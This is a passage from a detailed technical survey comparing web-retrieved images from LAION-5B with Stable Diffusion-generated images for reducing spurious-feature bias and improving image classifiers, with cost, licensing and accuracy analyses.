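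The return of the links did not by itself restore the search engine. In January 2024, a user reported on GitHub, where clip-retrieval's code is hosted, that the LAION-5B service was down, and the report was still open that June. Clip-retrieval is free, so researchers can run their own service. Vespa's *Billion Scale Image Search* describes another way to build one, and ClickHouse offers 100 million of the LAION-5B vectors for download. People who still have an old index can compare it with the Re-LAION-5B list and delete every entry missing from the list, as LAION recommends for anything derived from the original collection.

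Smaller collections are easier to search but contain fewer rare combinations. After LAION-5B went offline, developers published a search index on Hugging Face for DataComp-12M, which has about 12 million pictures. If aircraft are as common there as in LAION-2B, Geng and colleagues' search and filter would yield about 720 pictures of them, or about seven for each of the 100 types. If one in a hundred of those pictures showed the aircraft in an unusual setting, the search would yield about seven such pictures across all types.

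Generators can also be withdrawn. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face in August 2024, after Stanford researchers identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Anyone who has downloaded a generator can keep running it, but a list of image links is useful only while the websites keep the images online.

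### Copyright and privacy

LAION released the original links and captions under a licence that allows almost any use, but the pictures remain under their owners' copyright. A project that retrieves thousands of photographs may therefore need to consider the rights of thousands of owners. LAION also advised against using LAION-5B for finished commercial products.

Generated pictures still come with some legal restrictions. Stable Diffusion has its own licence, and its makers trained it on many of the same copyrighted pictures. Edited pictures are also based on an existing data set, which may have its own restrictions. ImageNet's terms, for example, allow only non-commercial research.

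Pictures of people raise further concerns about privacy and consent. While LAION was reviewing the collection, Human Rights Watch reported 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed all the links it found in the collection. A search for blond men to balance CelebA would collect photographs of real people who had not agreed to be in a training set.

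Geng and colleagues point out that retrieval is impossible when a generator's training data is private or proprietary. For instance, a hospital might be able to share a generator trained on its scans but not the scans themselves. Whether that protects patients depends on how much the generator has memorised.

### When each route is cheaper

Retrieval takes fewer resources than generation when a search index already exists and the collection contains enough matching pictures. The computing then takes minutes, however many pictures the project needs, and most of the work is checking the results. Retrieval is most likely to have this advantage when the missing combination is rare only in the training set, as in MetaShift.

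Without an index, the cheaper route depends on scale. If downloading costs almost nothing and the generator needs no personalisation, generation takes less computing when

n < s · F / c,

where s and c are the values for generation and F is the cost of indexing the collection. For a collection of 10 million pictures, with Geng and colleagues' speed and 30% of the generated pictures kept, the two routes cost the same at about 3,500 usable pictures. For LAION-5B, the threshold is about 2.1 million. If 100 projects shared the cost of that index equally, it would fall to about 21,000 for each.

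These thresholds assume that generation and retrieval need the same number of usable pictures. If two generated pictures improve a classifier only as much as one retrieved picture, the thresholds fall by half.

Searching does not help with combinations that hardly exist on the web, because s for retrieval is then close to zero. The remaining options are generating, editing or pasting images. Pasting takes little computing but some labour. Marking birds for AutoBackSwap took a person about four hours, twice the GPU time for generating 14,383 images at half a second each.

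## Accuracy on biased training sets: generated against retrieved images

These cost comparisons assume that a generated image and a retrieved one are equally useful for training. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding each kind to the same biased training sets. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, now an old generator, and ResNet-18, a small classifier. Later studies of biased training sets have mostly compared generators with one another, so theirs is probably still the most direct evidence.

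### How the comparison worked

Each of the three tests has one known spurious feature: the background in ImageNet-9 (2,835 training images), texture in the cue-conflict test (9,600), and gender, which predicts hair colour, in a subset of CelebA (5,000). Yuan and colleagues prepared four new images for each original, or between 11,340 and 38,400 per test.

For ImageNet-9, the prompts placed each class in settings chosen at random from a list of 40. For the texture test, they named 32 materials and styles, such as "marble statue", "stained glass" and "watercolor painting". For CelebA, they paired blond hair with men and other hair colours with women.

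For retrieval, Yuan and colleagues entered prompts into the public search engine for LAION-5B, which includes Stable Diffusion's training pictures. The texture test may slightly favour generation, because Yuan and colleagues began with 18 styles and added the other 14 after looking at the generated pictures. Adding them lowered texture bias by a further 2.8 points. A list refined by looking at search results might have suited retrieval better.

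The classifier started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained for another 30 epochs. Each batch paired every original image with one of its four new images, so original and new images had equal influence.

On CelebA, this creates the same possible shortcut as in the balanced Waterbirds set. A network that used it would still fail on real portraits where the link between gender and hair colour is reversed. But adding generated pictures raised accuracy on those portraits from 77.2% to 90.0%, so the network cannot have relied heavily on the shortcut.

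### Results for background, texture and gender

The table shows how much the classifier depended on each spurious feature, so lower figures are better. The last column gives the best result from the three editing methods (SDEdit, ControlNet and InstructPix2Pix).

| Measure | Standard training | Text-to-image | Retrieval | Best editing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background: bias gap on ImageNet-9 | 12.48 | 6.17 | 6.29 | 9.26 (InstructPix2Pix) |
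| Texture: texture bias | 72.45 | 51.21 | 51.94 | 53.58 (InstructPix2Pix) |
| Gender: bias gap on CelebA with the link reversed | 22.28 | 8.8 | 20.7 | 9.9 (ControlNet) |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval does worse than most generative techniques at reducing reliance on spurious features. Their results support this only for CelebA, where retrieval came last of the five ways of adding images. On background and texture, it came a close second to text-to-image generation and beat all three editing methods. The description on their project page, "a surprisingly effective alternative", fits those two results better.

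On ImageNet-9, the classifier trained with generated pictures got 50 more of the 810 test pictures right when the background came from the same class than when it came from a random class. For the classifier trained with retrieved pictures, the difference was 51.

On CelebA, retrieval reached 77.9% accuracy when the spurious correlation was reversed, less than a percentage point above standard training. L2D, an older method that alters images during training, reached 82.0%.

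The results are similar when the test randomises the link between gender and hair colour instead of reversing it. Accuracy drops by 11.0 points with standard training, 9.3 with retrieval and 5.2 with text-to-image generation. These drops are calculated from the published accuracies. They differ from the figures Yuan and colleagues list for this gap, which are accuracy on the randomised test minus accuracy on the reversed test.

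### Why retrieval may have failed on CelebA

The published results do not show why retrieval worked on two tests and failed on the third, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The background and texture prompts mostly describe things that people photograph or make and then name in captions, such as a dog on a beach or a bronze statue of a bear. A search engine should find plenty of pictures of them. Blond men are not rare on the web either, so a shortage of pictures probably doesn't explain the CelebA result.

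The search may have returned images of the wrong people. The CelebA prompts use the spelling "blonde", which English captions apply mostly to women, and CLIP may associate it with women even when the query also includes "male". The prompts for the other class use "non-blonde". If the search query did too, CLIP may have matched "blonde" and ignored "non", because it often fails to capture how words in a query relate to each other. Blond women would then have entered the training set labelled "not blond". Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so it could have made the same mistakes, but its good result suggests that it mostly did not.

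The retrieved images may also have looked too different from those in CelebA, which are close-up portraits. A web search can return full-length photos, group photos or drawings. Image generators tend to make the subject large and central, so a generated image of a blond man probably looks more like a CelebA portrait than a retrieved one does.

Most of the 20,000 retrieved pictures probably had the wrong gender, the wrong hair colour or an unsuitable style, since a modest number of bad search results could not explain such a complete failure. If only one in twenty had been a suitable portrait with the right label, the training set would have gained 1,000 useful counterfactual pictures. On Waterbirds, just 240 images in the rare groups changed worst-group accuracy by more than 40 points. Labelling a few hundred of the retrieved pictures by hand would show which problem was the most common.

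### A smaller gap with lower accuracy

A bias gap is a difference between two accuracies, so it can shrink because the higher one falls. The table gives the percentage accuracies used to calculate the ImageNet-9 gaps. It also includes PixMix, an ordinary augmentation method that blends training images with fractals and similar patterns.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Background from same class | Background from random class | Bias gap |
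|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.16 | 86.02 | 73.54 | 12.48 |
| With text-to-image | 90.12 | 75.80 | 69.63 | 6.17 |
| With retrieval | 91.60 | 80.12 | 73.83 | 6.29 |
| With InstructPix2Pix | 92.84 | 88.15 | 78.89 | 9.26 |
| With PixMix | 97.04 | 91.96 | 79.76 | 12.20 |

Text-to-image generation has the smallest gap between accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds, but also the lowest accuracy in all three conditions. Compared with standard training, it lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on same-class backgrounds and 3.9 points on random ones. PixMix raised accuracy by about 6 points on both, so its gap hardly changed.

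A classifier that stops using the background should lose some accuracy when the background matches the object, because it gives up a useful clue, and gain accuracy when the background is random, because the background no longer misleads it. Training with images from text-to-image generation lowered accuracy on matching backgrounds but did not raise it on random ones.

A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose that for each picture the classifier does one of three things. It recognises the object (with probability r), answers with the class of the background (b), or guesses among the nine classes (g). Its accuracies are then

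A_same = r + b + g/9,

A_rand = r + b/9 + g/9.

The gap between the two accuracies is 8b/9, so it depends only on b. Because r + b + g = 1, we can calculate r from the accuracy on random backgrounds, A_rand, as r = (9 · A_rand − 1)/8. The table shows the values these formulas give for the results, in percent.

| Training | Recognises the object | Follows the background | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
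| Standard | 70 | 14 | 16 |
| With text-to-image | 66 | 7 | 27 |
| With retrieval | 71 | 7 | 22 |
| With InstructPix2Pix | 76 | 10 | 13 |
| With PixMix | 77 | 14 | 9 |

These figures are rough because real classifiers combine clues instead of choosing one. Generated and retrieved pictures both appear to have halved the classifier's use of the background, but mostly replaced it with guessing. InstructPix2Pix reduced the use of the background less, but it also helped the classifier recognise the objects.

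Whether the smaller gap is worth having depends on how often backgrounds will match the objects where the classifier is used. If a share m of them match, the expected accuracy is

m · A_same + (1 − m) · A_rand.

On these figures, standard training beats text-to-image generation for every value of m, because both its accuracies are higher. Retrieval beats standard training only when m is below about 5%. PixMix beats every other method in the table for every m. This changes only if backgrounds become misleading, for example if most dogs appear on backgrounds typical of birds.

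PixMix did not help on CelebA, however. Its gap there was 22.7 points, slightly larger than that of standard training, presumably because blending patterns into images does not separate hair colour from gender. Yuan and colleagues note that ordinary augmentation and generated images can be combined, but they tested them separately.

It is also uncertain why adding generated pictures lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Two possible causes are the gap between real and synthetic images and the choice of backgrounds. *ForAug* (2025) argues that backgrounds generated from prompts are likely to change the mix of backgrounds in a training set, especially when the generator is biased. But adding retrieved pictures, which are real, also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, by 3.6 points compared with 5.0 for generated ones. Much of the loss may therefore come from problems that both methods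 share, such as wrong labels and backgrounds unlike those in ImageNet-9.

On the other two tests, pictures from text-to-image generation reduced the bias and raised accuracy. In the texture test, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 81.8% to 86.4% with generated pictures and to 85.9% with retrieved ones. On CelebA with the link reversed, generated pictures raised accuracy by almost 13 points, while accuracy on ordinary portraits fell by less than one point.

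Texture bias can also hide differences in accuracy, because it leaves out the pictures for which the classifier names neither the texture nor the shape. Yuan and colleagues list an accuracy on the cue-conflict pictures that appears to be the share for which the classifier names the shape. It was 33.9% with retrieval and 26.2% with InstructPix2Pix, although their texture biases differ by less than 2 points. Together, the accuracies and texture biases imply that the classifier trained with InstructPix2Pix named neither the shape nor the texture for about 44% of the pictures, compared with 29% for retrieval.

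Worst-group accuracy is harder to misread, because doing worse on the other groups cannot raise it. It should still be given with average accuracy, which can fall as worst-group accuracy rises. For example, when Luo and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA with SAGE, average accuracy fell from 95.5% to 90.1%. Yuan and colleagues do not use worst-group accuracy in these comparisons, but it cannot be higher than the average accuracy on their reversed CelebA test, which is 90.0% for text-to-image generation and 77.9% for retrieval.

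### How much of the difference could be chance

The ImageNet-9 test has only 810 pictures. The standard error of an accuracy p is then

√(p(1 − p) / 810),

or about 1.6 points when p is 73.5%. For the difference between two classifiers it is about 2.2 points if their errors are independent. It is probably somewhat smaller here, since all the classifiers face the same pictures and tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

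On random backgrounds, text-to-image generation scored 3.9 points below standard training, a gap of less than two standard errors. This is weak evidence that the generated images did harm, and nothing suggests that they helped. Retrieval scored 0.3 points above standard training, a difference of about two images. InstructPix2Pix beat standard training by 5.3 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, and PixMix beat it by about three standard errors. PixMix's lead over InstructPix2Pix is too small to be meaningful.

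The gaps are even less certain, because each combines two measurements. Under the same assumption, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 3 points. The gap falls from 12.5 points with standard training to about 6 with generated or retrieved images, a drop of about two standard errors. The gaps for text-to-image generation and InstructPix2Pix differ by only about one standard error.

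Accuracy also varies from one training run to the next. For every method that adds pictures, each ImageNet-9 accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correctly classified test pictures, which suggests that it comes from a single run. On random backgrounds, SDEdit scored 4.3 points lower in this comparison than in the same paper's inpainting test, slightly more than the gap between text-to-image generation and retrieval. Luo and colleagues found similar variation on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across three runs of standard training.

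The CelebA result is much more reliable. Generation beat retrieval by 12.1 points on 1,000 test portraits, a lead of more than seven standard errors. In the texture test, the 0.7-point difference between the two is well within the sampling error.

### Unfamiliar styles and settings

Yuan and colleagues also compared generated and retrieved images on PACS and three similar data sets, where the test pictures come from a different domain (a style or setting) than the training pictures. Generation and retrieval both used short prompts that named the class and the test domain. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent, averaged over every choice of training domain.

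| Data set | Classes | Standard training | SDEdit | Text-to-image | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 61.96 | 76.43 | 83.72 | 82.90 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 61.94 | 64.66 | 67.63 | 70.14 |
| NICO++ | 60 | 69.95 | 71.12 | 71.54 | 70.42 |
| DomainNet | 345 | 25.26 | 31.94 | 40.77 | – |

Text-to-image generation beat retrieval by about a point on PACS and NICO++. Yuan and colleagues list no retrieval accuracy for DomainNet, but they report that retrieval did worse than generation there too. Retrieval did better on OfficeHome, which contains everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and photographs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that retrieval did well on PACS and OfficeHome because Stable Diffusion's training data contains ample pictures of their classes in the right styles. Product pictures should be especially easy to find, since many LAION captions are product names.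 DomainNet has far more classes, and its six styles include infographics and quick doodles, so many of its combinations of class and style may have few good matches on the web.

The PACS average covers results that differ by type of training image. In the ResNet-18 version of the experiment, retrieval beat generation by 75.5% to 71.3% when the training images were photographs, but generation led by 2 to 4 points when they were paintings, cartoons or sketches.

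Yuan and colleagues tested whether one kind of image was closer to the test set by computing the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of a network's features in two sets of images. On PACS, the distance to the test images was 276.8 for text-to-image generation and 276.9 for retrieval. It was nearly the same for SDEdit, at 277.8, even though SDEdit led to much lower accuracy, so FID is too coarse to predict which images will train the better classifier.

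On NICO++, prompt wording mattered more than the choice between generation and retrieval. The dataset's domains have vague names such as "dim" and "rock". When a language model expanded these into fuller descriptions, SDEdit's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.7%, above both text-to-image generation and retrieval with the short prompts.

Counterfactual training images are harder to find than the images retrieved for PACS and OfficeHome. A search for a painting of a dog has many possible matches, and any of them will do. Images of waterbirds in forests are rare, and both the bird and the forest have to be right. Retrieval's good results on PACS and OfficeHome are therefore weak evidence of how well it would fill the rare groups of a biased training set.

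### Newer generators

Repeating the comparison with current models could change the result in either direction. Newer generators follow prompts more closely, which should help with unusual combinations. But Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that, when the prompt was just the class name, classifiers trained only on generated pictures did worse with newer generators. They did not test counterfactual prompts or mixtures of real and generated pictures.

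Fine-tuning the generator may matter more than its age. Yuan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning in the main comparison. If fine-tuning had helped as much on ImageNet-9 as it helped Basu and colleagues on Waterbirds, generation would probably have beaten retrieval there. However, fine-tuning helped less consistently on the other data sets Basu and colleagues tested.

Yuan and colleagues used a simple search in 2024, so retrieval also had room to improve. Marking search results as good or bad, as AdaVision's users do, might have corrected the pictures retrieved for CelebA. Papers on newer methods rarely compare them with retrieval. Luo and colleagues' main comparison in September 2026, for instance, includes many methods that reuse the training images but none that retrieves new ones.

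## Accuracy in ordinary classification: why retrieved images have usually won

Most other direct comparisons of generated and retrieved images use ordinary classification tasks, with no planted bias and with test images that resemble the training images. These comparisons measure how well the added images show what each class looks like. Images can do that well and still repeat every spurious correlation in the original data, so the results are evidence about image quality, not robustness.

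### Doubling a tenth of ImageNet

In 2023, a research team trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 126,861 ImageNet photographs, about a tenth of the full training set. They then doubled the set with generated or retrieved images and trained the network again. Ten methods generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some changed only the prompt. Others learned a vector or a new word for each class from its training pictures, and two of these also fine-tuned the generator. The retrieval method took the LAION-5B pictures whose CLIP vectors were closest to that of a short prompt naming the class.

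| Added images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Training pictures with noise added and removed (Boomerang) | 56.3 |
| Generated from "A photo of [class name]" | 60.1 |
| The same, without spaces in the class name | 60.0 |
| Generated from prompts with definitions and varied backgrounds | 60.8 |
| Generated from CLIP's prompt templates | 60.9 |
| Generated from one learned vector per class | 60.8 |
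| Generated from five learned vectors per class | 60.9 |
| Generated with Textual Inversion | 61.0 |
| Generated with a learned vector and a fine-tuned generator (Imagic) | 61.0 |
| Generated with Textual Inversion and a fine-tuned generator | 61.2 |
| Retrieved from LAION-5B | 62.6 |
| More photographs from ImageNet | 70.2 |

Retrieval beat all ten generative methods, leading the best of them by 1.4 points, or about six standard errors. Duplicates cannot explain the lead, because the team found only 11 test images among the retrieved ones. The team also left out ten classes for which the search returned too few images. This omission favours retrieval, but ten classes in a thousand could hardly change the average.

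Retrieved images still helped much less than additional ImageNet photographs, which raised accuracy by 13.0 points, compared with 5.4 for retrieved images and 4.0 for the best generated ones. Some search results showed the wrong thing. "Papillon", for example, is a breed of dog but also French for butterfly. The generator also made mistakes with this word, and it produced modern desktop computers, while those in ImageNet are about two decades old. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet made the computers look older but did not improve the images enough in other ways to match retrieval.

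Generating more images raised accuracy only slowly. The team estimated that reaching 62.6% would take four to five times as many generated images as retrieved ones.

Retrieval's lead nearly disappeared on other training sets. With all of ImageNet, accuracy was 76.1% without added images, 79.0% with retrieved ones and 78.8% with the best generated ones. On Caltech256, a smaller set of everyday objects, the figures were 59.3%, 68.4% and 68.2%. Both differences between retrieval and generation are well within the measurement error. These results are strong evidence that retrieval was at least as good as generation with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they show a clear advantage only on the reduced ImageNet.

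### Fine-tuning CLIP on five tasks

Geng and colleagues cite that experiment and extend the comparison to a pretrained network. They fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder for five classification tasks: ImageNet's 1,000 classes, textures, aircraft types, car models and flower species. The added images came either from Stable Diffusion 1.5 or from searches of LAION-2B, the generator's training dataset.

They measured accuracy with a zero-shot test and a linear probe. In the zero-shot test, the network classified the test pictures directly after fine-tuning, so its knowledge of the task came only from the added images and CLIP's original training. In the linear probe, they froze the network and trained a new last layer on the task's own training photographs. The probe measures whether the network's features are useful for the task, even if the added images did not teach it the classes.

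The difference was largest for aircraft:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.9 |
| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7 |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7 |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7 |

With equal numbers of images, retrieval raised accuracy by 17.8 points and generation by 3.8. Matching the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved images took about 500,000 generated ones, and the two sets matched only on the linear probe. In the zero-shot test, the network scored 39.5% after training on the retrieved images and 28.9% after training on the generated ones. The network seems to have learned from the generated images what kinds of features matter for aircraft, but not which features belong to which type.

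Geng and colleagues extrapolate from the ratio of 33 to 1 that nearly 5 million generated images would match all 139,000 retrieved ones. This seems optimistic given their accuracy figures. Between 139,000 and 500,000 generated images, accuracy rose by about 1.8 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 82.7% would take six more doublings, or roughly 30 million images, and the gains might stop before then.

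Aircraft was also the only task on which accuracy kept rising with more generated images. On textures, 110,000 of them raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but adding more lowered it again. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy, and adding more lowered it further. Retrieved images raised accuracy, or at least did not lower it, on all five tasks.

### Mixing the two kinds

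Generated images might still be worth adding if they contained useful information that the retrieved ones lacked. Geng and colleagues tested this on aircraft by adding increasing numbers of generated images to the 139,000 retrieved ones. The mixture did better than generated images alone but clearly worse than retrieved images alone.

Adding generated images to real ones sometimes helps. In the ImageNet experiment of 2023, nine of the ten generative methods improved on real photographs alone. That network was trained from scratch on about 130 photographs per class, whereas CLIP was already pretrained and had about 1,400 retrieved photographs per aircraft type. Aircraft types also differ in small details that a generator easily gets wrong. Mixing is probably most harmful when real images are plentiful and the classes are hard to tell apart. Geng and colleagues trained on the mixture all at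 once, so training first on generated images and then on real ones, as FFR does, might have worked better.

### Generator artefacts and wrong content

Generated images may contain artefacts, such as blurred edges or unnatural textures, even when their content is correct. They may also get the content wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but Geng and colleagues found many generated A320s with the wrong number or arrangement of engines or wheels.

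To separate the two causes, they added the generator's artefacts to the real, retrieved photographs by passing them through SDEdit. At low strength, the result shows the same aircraft in the same position but with traces of the generator. They fine-tuned CLIP on these altered photographs and repeated the experiment at increasing strengths.

Artefacts seem to do harm on aircraft, where even the weakest alteration lowered accuracy compared with the original photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy hardly changed until the strength reached 0.5. This difference makes sense, because slight blur may hide the engine details that distinguish two aircraft but still leaves a cat easy to recognise.

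Artefacts are only part of the problem. Photographs heavily altered at a strength of 0.5 had plenty of artefacts but still did much better than images generated from text. They kept the right number of engines, so the remaining difference must come largely from content. From a strength of 0.6, SDEdit began to damage the engines and wheels too, yet the altered photographs of aircraft still beat the generated images. Geng and colleagues suspect that the composition of the real photographs, such as the aircraft's position in the picture, also helps.

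The separation is imperfect because SDEdit can change small details of content at any strength. Adamkiewicz and colleagues isolated one source of artefacts more cleanly. Stable Diffusion works on compressed pictures, so they compressed and decompressed real ImageNet photographs without adding noise or using a prompt. A ResNet-50 trained on the results scored 70.5% on untouched photographs, while one trained on the originals scored 73.0%. When they filtered the pictures to leave only fine detail, the drop was much larger, from 51.6% to 37.6%.

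In the same study, a network trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from class names scored only 45.5%, which is 27.5 points below one trained on real photographs. Compression damages fine detail but accounts for only about 2.5 of those points. The rest comes from the denoising process and from what the pictures show.

### The data-processing argument

Geng and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect retrieval to do well. All of Stable Diffusion's information about aircraft comes from its training data, so the images it generates cannot contain more than that data does.

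The argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X be what a classifier needs to know, such as how an A320 differs from other aircraft. Let D be the generator's training data, and let Z be anything computed from D alone, such as the generator or its pictures. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about X. The theorem states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

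Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together hold about X can be split in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The vertical bar means "given". Someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X; Z | D) is zero. This leaves I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z), and the subtracted term cannot be negative.

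In practice, a generator loses much of the information in its training images. Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 gigabytes (the 8-gigabyte download contains two copies). LAION-2B has 2.32 billion pictures, so the model has about 1.7 bytes for each one. The model can store what many pictures have in common, but not every detail of a rarely photographed aircraft.

The theorem does not prove that retrieval must win, however, because a retrieved set is also computed from D and is subject to the same limit. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of pictures, so its output could in principle hold more information about aircraft than 139,000 retrieved photographs do, and only experiments can show whether it does.

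The limit also rises when information enters from outside. If S is an outside signal, such as a filter or a person's judgement, the bound becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D).

Li, Sun and Deng apply this to language models, but it also holds for images. Even Geng and colleagues used outside signals to produce their generated images. They wrote the prompts with the language model Llama 2 and filtered the images with a CLIP model trained on other data.

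### Replies to the argument

One reply, which Geng and colleagues themselves make, is that a generator can combine familiar things into pictures that its training data lacks. A picture of a gull in a bamboo forest may contain nothing new about gulls or bamboo, but adding it to the classifier's training set weakens the link there between gulls and water. The knowledge that this link is spurious comes from whoever wrote the prompt, so it is outside information in the sense of the second inequality. Retrieval can use the same knowledge only if such a picture already exists.

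A second reply is that generated images may be easier to learn from. The data-processing inequality concerns the amount of information present and assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption makes the theorem misleading for real networks. For example, the rules of a board game determine the best moves, so in principle self-play adds no information. Yet AlphaZero became superhuman through self-play, because computation turned the rules into patterns that a network could learn. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, but cautions that a high value does not guarantee better results on a particular task.

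Geng and colleagues' experiment supports the general point, even though retrieved images did better in it. The CLIP model they fine-tuned had already been trained on LAION-2B, which included the retrieved photographs of aircraft. Selecting those photographs and labelling them by type still raised accuracy by 17.8 points, so having the information somewhere in the training data was not enough.

Artificial images can sometimes present information better than the photographs they are made from. *SynGallery* (2026) tests this on recognising individual paintings, using catalogue photographs to render each painting in a gallery from several viewpoints. A network trained on 12,403 renders scored 73.5 on a measure of precision, compared with 67.2 for one trained on the same number of catalogue photographs. This is consistent with the theorem, because the renders add outside knowledge of how paintings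 look on a gallery wall. The case is also unusually easy for artificial images, since each render reproduces a known painting and does not have to invent its details.

The third reply is that, in practice, a generator may be available when its training data is not, and public collections may contain too few images of the subject. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) retrieves up to 500 images per class from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection, but only 10 per class for satellite images because the search found so few. Geng and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Zhou, Sahak and Ba adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. A network trained on the adapted model's output beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

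### Whether the result has held

Geng and colleagues compared retrieval with Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and all three did worse than retrieval. At the time, these were the only modern text-to-image models with public training data. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a generator from 2025 or 2026. It may be impossible to repeat it exactly with many of these generators, because their training data is not public. Researchers could still compare images from these generators with images retrieved from LAION, but the generators might have learned from images that are not in LAION.

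The closest recent evidence compares generated images with ImageNet. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100,000 images from each source, prompting the generators with only class names. The table gives more of their results, and the last column shows how well each network classified new images from the generator that produced its training images.

| Training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on generated images (%) |
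|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

The network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures classified new generated pictures almost perfectly but misclassified nine out of ten photographs. The pictures of each class were apparently so alike that the network could recognise them without learning how much real objects vary. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same decline when they trained networks to locate and outline objects. Given these figures, a newer generator prompted only with class names is unlikely to provide better training images than retrieval. But ImageNet's own photographs match the test set better than retrieved ones would, and detailed prompts would narrow the gap.

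Recent methods that guide the generator with real examples do much better. *LoFT* (2025) finds that generating more images from class names alone does not improve a CLIP classifier on ImageNet. Images generated with guidance from a few real photographs, however, train a better classifier than those photographs do. *Beyond Objects* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 on five photographs of each type of aircraft and generates 100 more, which raises a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 44.4% to 57.4%, compared with 50.0% for the best earlier method. On bird species, five photographs plus generated images give slightly higher accuracy than ten photographs (75.4% against 74.6%).

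*Beyond Objects* compares its method with seven others, none of which retrieves images. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise aims to compare diffusion-based methods with one another, mostly using Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the 2023 experiment on ImageNet, fine-tuning the generator did not make generated images match retrieved ones, but the generator could already depict most of the classes. Fine-tuning might succeed for aircraft or birds, where the generator has more room to improve, but a fair test would also use the real examples as queries for retrieval.

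Retrieved images can also help a generator depict subjects more accurately. *ImageRAG* (2025) searches a set of 350,000 LAION pictures for references and passes them to the generator along with the prompt. A GPT model scored how well the results showed species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. With retrieval, the score rose from 0.07 to 0.31 for FLUX and from 0.51 to 0.70 for SDXL. *ImageRAG* did not test classifiers trained on these images, but FLUX's low score without retrieval suggests that newer generators still produce wrong content.

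Geng and colleagues left robustness to future work, and a method that is worse on ordinary photographs may still be better on other kinds of images. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers only on generated images. Whenever accuracy on a small set of real photographs stopped rising, the method generated more images of the kind that left the classifier most uncertain. On ImageNet, this gave higher accuracy than training on a fixed set of 13 million generated images, and it used about a tenth as many. On sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, it also beat training on real photographs, by up to 15%.
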